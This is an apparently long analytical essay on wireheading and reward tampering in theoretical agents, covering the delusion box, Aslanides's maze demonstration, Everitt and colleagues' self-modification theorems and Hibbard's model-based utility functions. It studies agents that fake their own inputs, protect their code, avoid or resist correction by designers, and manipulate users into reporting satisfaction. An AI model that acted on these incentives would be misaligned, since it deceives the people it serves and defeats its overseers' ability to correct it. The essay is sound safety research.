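So far, using the box has posed no risk to the agents. Ring and Orseau add a risk by moving the agent's code into the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. An outside computer of unlimited speed runs whatever code is there. At each step the environment returns a percept and the code that will choose the next action. The environment can therefore effectively end the agent by replacing its code with code that no longer pursues the agent's goal.

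For comparison they define a survival agent. Its utility is 1 at every step when its code is the original code and 0 at every other step. They then ask how the reward-seeker compares with it, under two special conditions:

- The agent's code can only ever be the original or a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0.
- The agent can rewrite its reward and still receive everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, as ordinary information.

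Under these conditions the optimal reward-seeker behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. While its code is intact, it sets the box to output a reward of 1. If the environment replaces it with the simpleton, the reward is 0. Its reward therefore depends only on whether its code was intact, just as the survival agent's utility does. The two have the same horizon, so they rank plans in the same order. A plan that preserves the code for 800 of the next 1,000 steps has a value of 800 for both.

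The task no longer affects the ranking. A chess agent whose owners delete losing programs still has a reason to play well, but only until it finds a way to stop them from deleting it. This also weakens Hutter's reassurance about AIXI and drugs, because in this model the risk of death gives the agent a reason to protect its code but not to give up the box, since it can fake its reward without losing any of the information it needs to notice a threat.

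It is less clear how far the result extends beyond the special conditions. Ring and Orseau believe that it has "a more general meaning" and that real reward-seekers with a box could behave like survival agents under reasonable circumstances. But the exact equivalence depends on there being only one alternative to the original code. Suppose the environment could also install a different program that keeps the box set to 1. The survival agent would count this as death, but the reward-seeker would lose nothing, because its utility function values a 1 equally whichever program produces it. A weaker conclusion still carries over, that the reward-seeker has reason to make sure something keeps the high rewards coming. Preserving its own code is often a good way to do this, but it need not be the only one.

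An agent whose only goal is survival is not necessarily good at surviving. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes such an agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restores the code. Once the agent is confident that the action causes the deletion, it never takes the action again, so it will never learn whether the environment has changed and made the action harmless or even useful.

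A mortal goal-seeker needs real percepts to notice danger, but using the box generally means replacing them. It may first look for a safe state and use the box there. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating with the environment as ways to reach one. It may instead pursue its goal in the world, unless that is more dangerous. A mortal prediction-seeker has a similar problem, because it must learn about the world to live longer and will make prediction errors as it learns.

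The knowledge-seeker also has a reason to protect its code, since the simpleton can't learn, but it does not become a survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue this with a simpler, related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever its percept surprises it. This agent needs intact code to be surprised, but it can easily keep its code intact without being surprised. A reward-seeker with a box only has to survive to achieve its goal.

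### What the conclusion depends on

The goal-seeker's behavior is the best evidence that the delusion comes from an input-based utility function. The goal-seeker shares this kind of function with the reward-seeker, and it deludes itself even though it has no reward signal. The LessWrong post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* gives the same diagnosis of AIXI. Removing an agent's reward therefore does not solve the problem if its designers replace it with another target among its percepts. Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from a learned model of the environment instead.

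However, an input-based utility function does no harm if the agent can't control its inputs. An agent that can get the winning percept only by winning will try to win. The knowledge-seeker shows that there is also a third condition. Its utility depends entirely on its history, and it has the same box as the others, but it mostly leaves the box alone because no percepts it could make would score well for long. The full set of conditions is therefore a utility function over inputs, control over those inputs, and some input the agent can manufacture that earns a high score. Reward meets the last condition almost automatically, since a designer has to say which number is best.

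The delusion box arguments do not depend on AIXI's preference for simple environments. Hibbard points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that they hold for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, and that they would still hold for an agent that kept only its single most probable model of the world. Objecting that AIXI's prior is unrealistic therefore does not answer them.

Whether self-delusion counts as wireheading depends on the agent. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares the box with the experiment that gave wireheading its name, in which a rat pushed a bar to send current into the reward center of its brain. The analogy is exact for a reward-seeker, because its action raises the reward it observes. An agent without a reward signal takes the same kind of shortcut, but it is wireheading only in a looser sense because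 nothing in the agent corresponds to the current.

Ring and Orseau state that the agent uses the box once it assigns the box enough probability, which assumes that the agent has already learned about it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites them for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking", as though this were only a matter of time, but AIXI may never learn enough about the box to use it. A survey, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), reports that AIXI in general explores too little to reach optimal behavior even in the long run, and that a bad prior can make it perform poorly forever. Orseau himself proved the first of these results in 2010.

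Aslanides shows how a bad prior can stop an agent from exploring. He made an agent believe that the squares next to it were probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever, while waiting in its corner would lose it only 1. It sat in the corner for the whole simulation and never discovered that there were no traps. It would not have found a delusion box on the next square either, but it also did no useful work. The conclusion that reward-seekers end up using a box therefore applies to those that have found the opportunity, not to all of them.

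Hibbard also notes that the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau acknowledge this by calling them "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Some of the gaps are more serious than others. The reward-seeker's bound takes only a few lines of algebra, and anyone who accepts the setup should accept it. The prediction-seeker's case is looser because it applies a limit on errors for one environment to a whole class without proving that the limit carries over. The survival result covers agents that start out ignorant only if it extends from optimal agents to learning ones. Ring and Orseau expect that it does, but AIXI's poor exploration gives some reason to doubt it.

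### A demonstration in a small maze

Aslanides also built a version of the delusion box that a real program could use. In his usual maze, one tile holds a dispenser that gives 100 points on three steps out of four, and the agent loses 1 point per step when walking. The agent works like AIXI, except that it considers a limited set of candidate environments and estimates the value of its plans from a sample of possible futures. For the wireheading demonstration, he added a blue tile. An agent that steps on it changes its own sensors so that every later percept carries a reward equal to the largest whole number the software can safely handle, about 10¹⁶.

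The agent first searched for the dispenser. It could plan only six steps ahead, and as soon as the blue tile came within that range, it gave up the search and went straight to the tile. After that, every action brought the same enormous reward, so the agent had no reason to prefer useful work to anything else. Aslanides calls this a self-modification tile, but it changes the agent's inputs, not its utility function, so it is a delusion box in Ring and Orseau's sense.

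Aslanides put in every element that produces this result. He made reward the goal, placed the shortcut in the maze and set its payoff. The agent headed for the tile before ever stepping on it, so its model must already have included something about the tile's effect. He presents the demo as an illustration and remarks that wireheading is "almost by definition" the rational thing for a reinforcement learner to do.

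Ring and Orseau argued about an agent that no computer can run, so their conclusion might seem to depend on its unlimited foresight. The agent in the maze looked only six steps ahead and still took the shortcut. This shows that the behavior follows from its assumptions in a working program, though a weaker planner might have missed the tile. It doesn't show how often real agents will meet such an opportunity, or whether the systems people train have reward as their goal. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes these algorithms as models of rational behavior, not as practical methods of learning.

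The size of the reward also makes the test very easy. The dispenser gives 75 points per step on average, and the blue tile is worth more than a hundred trillion times as much, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance that it works would justify the trip. A tile that gave slightly more than the dispenser, and worked only some of the time, would have tested the more interesting part of Ring and Orseau's argument, which is how sure an agent has to be before it switches.

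## Whether an agent judges the future by its present goals or its future ones

Aslanides's agent could change the rewards that reached it, but it still added them up by the same rule. An agent that can edit its own program could also change the rule. Whether it has any reason to do so depends on whether it judges the change by the old rule or the new one. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 what follows in each case.

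In their model, every action combines something the agent does in the world, such as a chess move, with a choice of utility function for the next step. An agent that does not change its utility function picks the one it already has. The model exaggerates what a machine could do, since it lets the agent install any utility function at any step, but a guarantee for such an agent also covers agents with fewer opportunities. The model also assumes that the agent's past changes to its utility function do not affect the next percept or the score that a given utility function assigns to a history.

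### Three ways to value a plan

To value a plan, an agent needs a utility function to score each future step and a prediction of how it will act at that step. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ in these respects:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q_t^{\text{hedonistic}}&=\mathbb{E}_{\text{present policy}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
Q_t^{\text{ignorant}}&=\mathbb{E}_{\text{present policy}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]\\
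Q_t^{\text{realistic}}&=\mathbb{E}_{\text{later policies}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $Q_t$ is the value of an action at step *t*, and $h_k$ is the history through step *k*. The agent's present utility function is $u_t$, and $u_{k+1}$ is the one it will have after step *k*. 𝔼 is an average over possible futures. Its subscript shows whether the agent expects its present policy to choose all its later actions, or each action to be chosen by the policy it will have at that step.

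The hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have at that point. The ignorant agent scores every step by its present function and plans as if modifying itself could not change its policy. The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it expects that if its goal changes, its later self will act on the new goal. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) explain that the realistic agent imagines adopting a policy now that later events may alter, while the ignorant agent imagines following that policy forever.

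Designers who assume, as Hutter did with AIXI, that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself will usually build an ignorant one.

### One rewrite and three decisions

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a chess agent plays one game per step. It wins 60% of its games, so it earns an average of 0.6 per step by its present goal. Along with its next action, it can install a new goal that gives every outcome a score of 1. The new goal would give it no reason to play well, so suppose it would then win only 10% of its games. Its play in the step when it makes this choice is the same whether or not it installs the new goal, so the comparison can start from the following step.

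| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 | Refuses |

The discount factor doesn't affect the decisions, because changing it would multiply every number in the table by the same amount. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, which they take to express what its designers want. A rewrite is worth 1 by that measure, whichever agent makes it. The ignorant agent expects 6 because its forecast is wrong. The hedonistic agent's forecast is correct, since it will score 1 at every step by its new utility function.

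### What the theorems establish

Everitt and colleagues prove that always installing a goal that scores everything as 1 is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent. No utility function in the model can score a step above 1, so no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and installing this goal achieves that maximum whatever the agent does in the world. The result also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later policies. They suggest that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker with a delusion box. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down. Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

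The theorem for ignorant agents is that they assign equal value to two plans that differ only in a rewrite. This is because the rewrite is assumed to change neither the percepts nor the scores, and the agent overlooks the rewrite's effect on its later actions. Such an agent has no incentive to modify itself but may do so by accident, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

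The theorem for realistic agents is reassuring. If the agent's first policy is optimal, then every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. At each step of the proof, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would do worse after some possible percept. Because the agent gives every possible percept some probability, switching has a lower expected value than keeping the old policy, so an optimal agent will not switch. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because the realistic value of a plan is its expected score by the original function.

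Hibbard had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*, that an agent which changes itself only for a strict gain will alter neither its utility function nor its discounting. Everitt and colleagues point out that the same proof works for ignorant agents, which also see no strict gain in a rewrite. Their own theorem covers realistic agents however they break ties, whereas an agent that is indifferent to ruining itself is safe only as long as it breaks ties against doing so.

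The guarantee still assumes a perfect reasoner that knows what each modification will do. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that it fails for agents with bounded rationality. An agent that overlooks small losses might accept a slightly altered goal, and would then judge the next alteration by that goal instead of the original. The induction in the proof assumes that the agent makes no such mistakes.

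### Omohundro's claim that agents preserve their goals

The idea that capable agents will protect their goals is older than these theorems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his 2008 conference presentation of the argument, gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal, so it has reason to guard that goal beforehand.

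This argument assumes the realistic value function. The agent has to foresee that it will burn books if its goal changes, which an ignorant agent fails to do. It also has to count the burning as a loss by its present goal. A hedonistic agent would count it as a success, provided it expected to enjoy burning books at least as much as it now enjoys keeping them.

Omohundro claims that the drive appears in sufficiently powerful systems of any design, and supports this with the expected utility theorem. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing, so a system that improves itself will come to maximize the expected value of some utility function. But a hedonistic agent also maximizes an expected total, and its preferences can be consistent. Pressure toward consistency therefore gives it no reason to become realistic.

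A defender of Omohundro could say that the hedonistic agent does preserve its real goal, which is to score highly at every step by whatever utility function it has. It keeps this goal each time it rewrites the function, which is only a tool for meeting the goal. Omohundro allows an exception for agents whose utility depends on the utility function stored inside them, though he thinks nobody would want to design one. The hedonistic agent fits that description. This reply preserves the claim that agents keep their goals, but the goal kept is no longer the one the designers cared about, which was to play chess.

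Preserving a goal also doesn't help if the goal was badly chosen. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make the register as large as possible, it can keep that goal and increase the register without playing chess.

### Evaluating the future with the current reward function

In reinforcement learning, the closest thing to a utility function is often a program that takes in information about the world and returns a reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an agent has reason to tamper with that program. A standard agent maximizes the rewards that the program will actually return, including any it returns after the agent has edited it. If *k* is the present step, $S_t$ the state of the world at step *t*, and $\Theta_t$ the reward function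 in force at that step, the standard agent maximizes the left-hand sum:

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The right-hand sum is their alternative, current-reward-function optimization, which they credit to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines. The agent scores every future it imagines with the reward function it has now. Editing that function to always return 1 no longer appeals to the agent, because the edited function's output does not raise the score that the current function gives.

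This changes only one subscript, but it drops the reward stipulation. The agent still uses a reward function, but only to compare futures, and it no longer aims to receive the numbers that function will return.

Whether editing the reward program changes the agent's goal or only its inputs depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. For AIXI, whatever computes the reward is part of the environment, so editing it is another way to get better percepts. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a standard model cannot settle this, because someone has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function.

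They analyze the agents with causal influence diagrams, which show actions, states, reward functions and rewards as points, with arrows from each point to whatever it directly affects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward it counts. Such a chain does not guarantee that the agent has a reason.

The standard agent's first action affects its next reward function, which directly affects its next reward. Current-reward-function optimization removes the second link because the agent calculates that reward with its present function, which was in place before it acted and is therefore beyond its influence. But the next reward function may still matter through a longer chain. It affects the agent's next action, which affects the state of the world, which the present function evaluates.

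Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents by whether they take this longer chain into account. They call the conflict between earlier and later actions time inconsistency (TI). For example, an agent that switches from wanting rocks to wanting diamonds might spend its first steps pushing rocks into a goal area and its later steps clearing them out. A TI-considering agent foresees this conflict and accounts for it when planning. A TI-ignoring agent chooses each action as if its present goal will also guide all its later actions.

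A small grid world shows the difference. The designers want diamonds brought to a goal area, but the reward function at first mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A user standing on the agent's route corrects the function if the agent passes, and the agent can also flip either value by standing on a particular tile. The table gives the best policy for each agent, with *A* for actions, *S* for states and *R* for rewards.

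| Agent | Chain through the next reward function | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, TI-considering | A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current function, TI-ignoring | None | Walks past the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The TI-considering agent is the realistic agent of 2016 under a new name, and the TI-ignoring agent corresponds to the ignorant one. The ignorant agent's failure to account for changes to its goal looked like a defect in 2016, but it is useful here because it leaves the agent no reason to prevent those changes.

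Everitt and colleagues state the conditions these conclusions depend on. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score states of the world rather than later reward functions. For TI-considering agents, it must also carry no information about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might alter its reward function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

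Omohundro's exceptions show how the other conditions can fail. An agent might delete part of a bulky utility function to free up memory, or add a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals so that they believe its threats. In both cases the function affects the world without any further action by the agent. In another exception, the agent's utility depends on its own stored function, which breaks the requirement that the function score only states of the world.

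### Resistance to correction

The TI-considering agent in the grid world avoids the one person who could fix its goal. It would treat an arsonist and a well-meaning designer the same way, since either could replace its present goal.

Suppose the designers in the chess example decide that chess was the wrong task and want to install a new goal that would leave the agent earning only 0.1 per step by the old one. Accepting the change is worth 1. If the agent could prevent it for good by spending 15 steps earning nothing, the steps after that would be worth 0.9¹⁵ × 6, or about 1.24, so resisting would be the better plan. A hedonistic agent that has made itself content has a similar motive to resist, because restoring its old goal would cut its value from 10 to 6.

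Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, argues that most values would lead an agent to block any further change in its values. He adds that the problem is worse for an agent that learns its values while it works, because it has many opportunities to influence what it learns. Everitt and colleagues (2016) similarly argue that if designers plan to replace the utility function as the agent learns more about what they want, a realistic agent has reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also remove any exploration its designers programmed into it, since exploring usually lowers expected utility.

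An agent should therefore not always judge the future by its present goals. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, describes a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich at home or at work. Its present utility function favors neither place, so by that function there is no benefit in a plan that would get the sandwich to the right place. To behave sensibly, the drone has to use the utility function it will have after acting. It is still not a hedonist in the ordinary sense, because it updates its utility function from its history by a fixed rule and so cannot simply install an easier goal. One can equally describe it as having a single lasting goal, to bring the sandwich to the right place, and being unsure which place that is.

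TI-ignoring agents have no motive to resist correction, but they have other weaknesses. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Also, the agent in the grid world was corrected only because the user happened to stand along its route. If the user had stood in a far corner, the agent would have had no reason to go there and would have kept collecting rocks.

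This choice may already be built into common learning methods. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will choose the best available actions afterward. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring. Some versions of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent takes next, may be TI-considering.

### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

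Current-reward-function optimization requires a function that the agent can run on imagined futures. A programmer who presses a reward button doesn't give the agent one. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski uses this difference to separate two problems.

AIXI and similar agents have an incentive to hack whatever system supplies their reward, which Demski calls the "easy problem of wireheading." What he calls an observation-utility agent has no such incentive, because it uses that system to assess its plans instead of predicting what the system will output later.

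Judging the future by present goals leaves a hard problem unsolved when the agent is supposed to do what a person wants. Its designers have to define how much the person likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to. Suppose an assistant's utility function scores futures by how satisfied its user says she is. The assistant could pressure her into saying she is delighted without ever changing that function. Its present function gives that future a high score, so judging by present goals does not prevent the manipulation.

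Everitt equates the easy problem with what he calls reward function tampering, the hard problem with feedback tampering, and observation-utility agents with agents that optimize their current reward function. Feedback tampering means influencing the information used to train or correct a reward function. The 2021 paper classifies it as a form of reward function tampering, so that term now covers both of Demski's problems, the easy one of edits to the program and the hard one of influence over the people who shape it.

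A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to tamper with feedback or to seek it. For designers who want an agent that plans to learn, Everitt and colleagues consider learning processes whose expected result doesn't depend on what the agent does. In one version, the agent pursues the intended reward function and treats the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the grid world, this agent goes to the user as soon as it can, provided it knows the user is trustworthy. In another version, the agent works out which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, and pursues that one.

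Both versions have drawbacks. An agent that seeks information about its goal might interrogate the user by force. The version that treats feedback as evidence depends on the designers' assumptions about how feedback relates to what people want, which the agent cannot check against data because it never observes the intended rewards. The other version may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

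Demski discusses a different approach, in which the agent chooses each action for the approval a person would give that action and does not plan for total approval over time. This removes the incentive to arrange future approval, but designers have to trust the agent's learned model of human judgment and give up some of the advantages of planning ahead.

Everitt could not place tampering with the reward function's inputs, as in the delusion box, under either of Demski's headings. An agent can put a picture in front of the camera without interfering with its reward function or its user.

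## Goals defined over the world instead of the reward

An agent whose goal refers to what its camera shows has a motive to put a picture in front of the camera. To remove that motive, a designer has to define the goal over something else. Daniel Dewey argued for doing so in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He objected that reinforcement learning agents only ever have one goal, to maximize expected reward, whichever events their designers choose to reward. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* addressed both this problem and Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

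### Scoring the whole history

The mildest remedy changes only what the agent adds up. AIXI ranks possible futures by their total reward. Dewey's observation-utility maximizer ranks them by a utility function *U* that its designers write:

$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\quad\longrightarrow\quad\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\,U(h)$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the history before step *k*, and *h* is a complete history through the last step, *m*. *P* is the probability the agent assigns to *h* if it takes action $a_k$ and chooses well afterward.

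This agent differs from a reward maximizer, although both maximize a number. It calculates the number itself, as in current-reward-function optimization, so it has no incoming signal to seize. It also has no reason to manipulate the people who would otherwise hand out its rewards, unless *U* depends on what they do.

However, Dewey's formula allows a better goal without specifying one. The class of observation-utility maximizers is so wide that membership in it doesn't constrain an agent's behavior. For any agent, let *U* be 1 for histories in which every action is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 for all others. Maximizing this *U* reproduces the agent exactly. AIXI belongs to the class, with total reward as its *U*, and so does Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, which uses the delusion box.

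Dewey's agents plan up to a last step, but Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to utility functions over endless histories, which need not contain rewards. They do so partly for safety. They write that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense no matter what rewards they gave it, so it makes sense to study agents whose final goals a user can specify. They also point out that theorists chose reward as the target because reinforcement learning seemed promising, whereas developers now train frontier systems primarily to predict the next token, though reinforcement learning is still important.

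Their main condition is that the utility function be continuous, which means roughly that a long enough beginning of a history nearly determines its utility. More exactly, for any infinite history ω, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories that share its first *n* steps must both approach the utility of ω as *n* grows. Discounted reward meets this condition because the rewards after a late step can add very little to the total.

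Under this condition, Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists. Their argument relies on the compactness of the space of histories. Roughly, compactness ensures that a sequence of better and better policies converges to some policy, and continuity ensures that this policy attains the value the sequence approaches.

Their counterexample shows what goes wrong without continuity. An agent can take action 1 at any time. If it first does so at step *t*, it scores 1 − 1/*t*, and if it never does, it scores 0. Waiting one more step always raises the score, for example from 0.9 at step 10 to about 0.91 at step 11, but waiting forever scores 0, so no policy is optimal. The function is discontinuous because the history in which the agent waits forever scores 0, although it shares its first million steps with a history that scores almost 1. Discounting solves the problem. If each step of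 delay multiplies the score by 0.9, the best time to act is step 4.

Designers who replace reward with a general utility function must also decide how to value histories that end early, because some of AIXI's candidate programs stop producing percepts. With ordinary rewards, the agent receives nothing after that point. Wyeth and Hutter describe an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the history before the reward arrives. If the first step has weight 1/2 and each later step has half the weight of the one before, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1 and always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3. For a general utility function, the designer can treat the ending as death and assign scores to finite histories, or treat it as ignorance and let the agent assume the worst continuation. The two rules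 agree for ordinary discounted reward if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward.

### What marking down the box would buy

Wyeth and Hutter's histories record actions as well as percepts, so a utility function could give no credit for any step at which the agent had a delusion box switched on. They do not discuss this use, and what follows is an inference from their definitions. The rule would work in Ring and Orseau's setup because each action includes the program for the box, so faked percepts would earn nothing.

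The rule has to work step by step. If a designer gave a score of 0 to any endless history in which the agent ever used the box, and 1 to all others, the function would not be continuous. A history in which the agent never uses the box can share its first million steps with one in which the agent uses it at the next step, yet the first would score 1 and the second 0. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem would not cover that function, although never using the box is clearly a best policy.

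It is hard to know which of a real robot's actions to penalize, because the same motor command may scrub the floor or hold a photograph up to the camera, depending on where the robot is standing. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider it very hard to predict which sequences of movements will subvert an agent's sensors. The robot's goal would also still be to get the right camera image, so if its designer penalized one way of faking that image, the robot would have reason to look for another, such as persuading a visitor to hold up the photograph. Penalizing actions therefore protects against the kinds of tampering that the designer foresaw, but the goal is still about inputs.

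Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as changing the relation between the reward function's input and the task beyond the range the designers intended. Turning a camera is usually harmless, but taping pictures of diamonds to its lens is not. In their example, an agent sees only four tiles of a grid. It can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, and the diamond then follows it around.

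Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function over histories can remove the problem if some fixed policy reliably does the task. The function gives reward only as long as the agent has done exactly what that policy would do, which in the grid is to step up, step right and stop. The same construction turns any agent into an observation-utility maximizer. They acknowledge that it has little practical use, since a designer who knew the right policy could usually just program it. Designers need a function that detects whether the task is done and leaves the agent to find out how to do it.

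### Scoring an inferred state of the world

Hibbard's proposal starts from an observation about himself. He can't see his dogs, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them he believes they are resting. He cares about their happiness and judges it by his mental model of the house. If he watches a film in the evening, he will see and hear false events, but he will use them to update his model of a make-believe world and leave his model of the kitchen alone. He would avoid a delusion that stopped him from knowing how the dogs were.

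Everitt and Hutter connect such agents with Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about the experience machine, a device that gives its user the most pleasant delusions while making them useless to the real world. A reinforcement learner would enter the machine, but an agent whose utility depends on the state of the world would not.

Hibbard turns this into two steps. The agent first finds the program $q_0$ that best explains its history, and then computes utility from what that program implies about the world:

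$$q_0=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,2^{-|q|}\qquad\qquad u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

The left-hand formula balances how well a program *q* predicts the history against the program's length |*q*|. In the right-hand formula, *z* is a sequence of internal states the program might have gone through, such as the dogs' past locations. The agent scores each possible sequence and weights the scores by probability. It learns the model in a training period, during which a separate utility function makes it explore, and then switches to its real goal.

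Suppose a cleaning robot has a box that can make its camera show a clean room. When the robot cleans, it succeeds 90% of the time. If it doesn't clean, there is a 5% chance that someone else has cleaned the room. The camera is accurate when the box is off.

| Plan | Input-based utility: 1 if the camera shows a clean room | Model-based utility: 1 if the room is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, with the box off | 0.9 | 0.9 |
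| Turn on the box and don't clean | 1 | 0.05 |
| Clean, then turn on the box | 1 | 0.9 |

With an input-based utility function, the robot turns on the box, and if cleaning takes any effort at all, it doesn't clean. With a model-based one, it cleans. Both robots would receive the same picture from the box, but the second takes into account how the picture got there. With the box on, a clean room and a dirty room would produce the same picture, so the probability that the room is clean stays at

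$$\frac{0.05\times 1}{0.05\times 1+0.95\times 1}=0.05.$$

With the box off, only a clean room would produce that picture, so the probability that the room is clean rises to 1. The robot can distinguish the two cases only because its history includes its actions as well as its observations, which is why Hibbard insists that utility depend on both.

In the table, the second robot has no reason to keep the box off once it has cleaned, but it does have one when it needs information. Suppose a dog muddies one of two rooms at random, and the robot has time to clean only one. If the robot can see the rooms, it goes to the muddy one and succeeds 90% of the time. If it can see only the picture, it has to guess and succeeds only 45% of the time.

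Hibbard's own examples concern this need for information. In one of them, the world contains a hidden bit that takes a new random value only every fourth step. The agent observes the bit unless it is using the box, and it scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the bit's present value. If it keeps watching, it knows the answer on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. It leaves the box off because with the box on it would have to guess every time and would average only 0.5.

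In his other example, the agent has to match a bit that it never observes. It sees two other bits, which usually cycle through seven patterns. Two bits alone could not store a position in such a cycle, so the agent infers that the world contains a third. The cycle has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, which makes old observations less and less reliable. Using the box would again lower the agent's score by blinding it.

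These examples support less than the cleaning robot example might suggest. In both, the agent can't change the hidden bits, so its whole task is to guess them well, which requires observation. It never has to choose between improving the world and faking the improvement. Hibbard also admits that he has no general proof, and that in a fully predictable world an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on further observation. Such an agent would gain nothing from the box, but it would have no reason to avoid it either.

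### When the model is wrong

The robot never has direct access to the room. It learns its model from its inputs, so its utility still depends on them, though less directly. Any agent is in the same position. The model-based robot differs in that it can discount an input it knows it produced itself, but only if its model includes the box.

Suppose the robot discovers a switch that makes its camera always show a clean room. In one model of the world, the switch turns on a box, and in another, it cleans the room. If the robot settles on the second model, it will press the switch and stop working, even though its utility function refers to the room. This is a mistake about the world, and a designer can hope to correct it with better evidence. The input-based robot would press the switch without being mistaken about anything, and better evidence would only confirm that the switch produces the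 input it seeks.

The agent in Hibbard's example of the observed bit gets this evidence by experiment. If it turns the box on for a step or two and then off, the earlier value usually returns, so something behind the camera must have stored it. The robot could also turn the switch off and find the old dirt still there. But if the switch permanently replaced everything the robot could perceive, the robot couldn't tell from later percepts which model was right. It would have to rely on its earlier experience and its preference for short programs, and the false model might be the shorter one.

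Everitt and colleagues reach a similar limit with belief-based rewards, their version of Hibbard's idea. A planning agent often keeps a belief state, a compact summary of its history that it uses to predict what it will observe. They propose feeding this summary to the reward function instead of the raw percepts. The summary can't contain more information than the history. Also, if designers train the agent's model to predict observations, training pushes the model to track the dirt only if some possible later observation would reveal it. One partial remedy is to give reward only when it is clear that the task is done, so that the agent has a reason to produce clear evidence.

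Belief-based rewards work in the diamond grid because the agent starts with an undistorted view and can restore it later. If it tries to add a fifth fake diamond, all the fakes disappear. An accurate predictor therefore has to store where the real diamonds are.

The reward function also has to interpret the belief state correctly. Everitt and colleagues point out that one model might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the model changed from one format to the other, the same reward function would encourage the opposite behavior. A TI-considering agent may therefore try to prevent its model from changing, even if the change would make the model more accurate. A TI-ignoring agent has no motive to interfere, provided the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

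### Which part of the model the goal refers to

The designer cannot identify the variable that stands for the room in the robot's model before the robot has learned that model. Hibbard proposes that the designer write a specification, which could include text, images or sounds, and that the agent search its learned model for whatever matches. His example is a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find something in its model that fits the description of John Smith, and then something about him that counts as health. It may find no match, in which case it fails or keeps looking, or it may find several that fit equally well.

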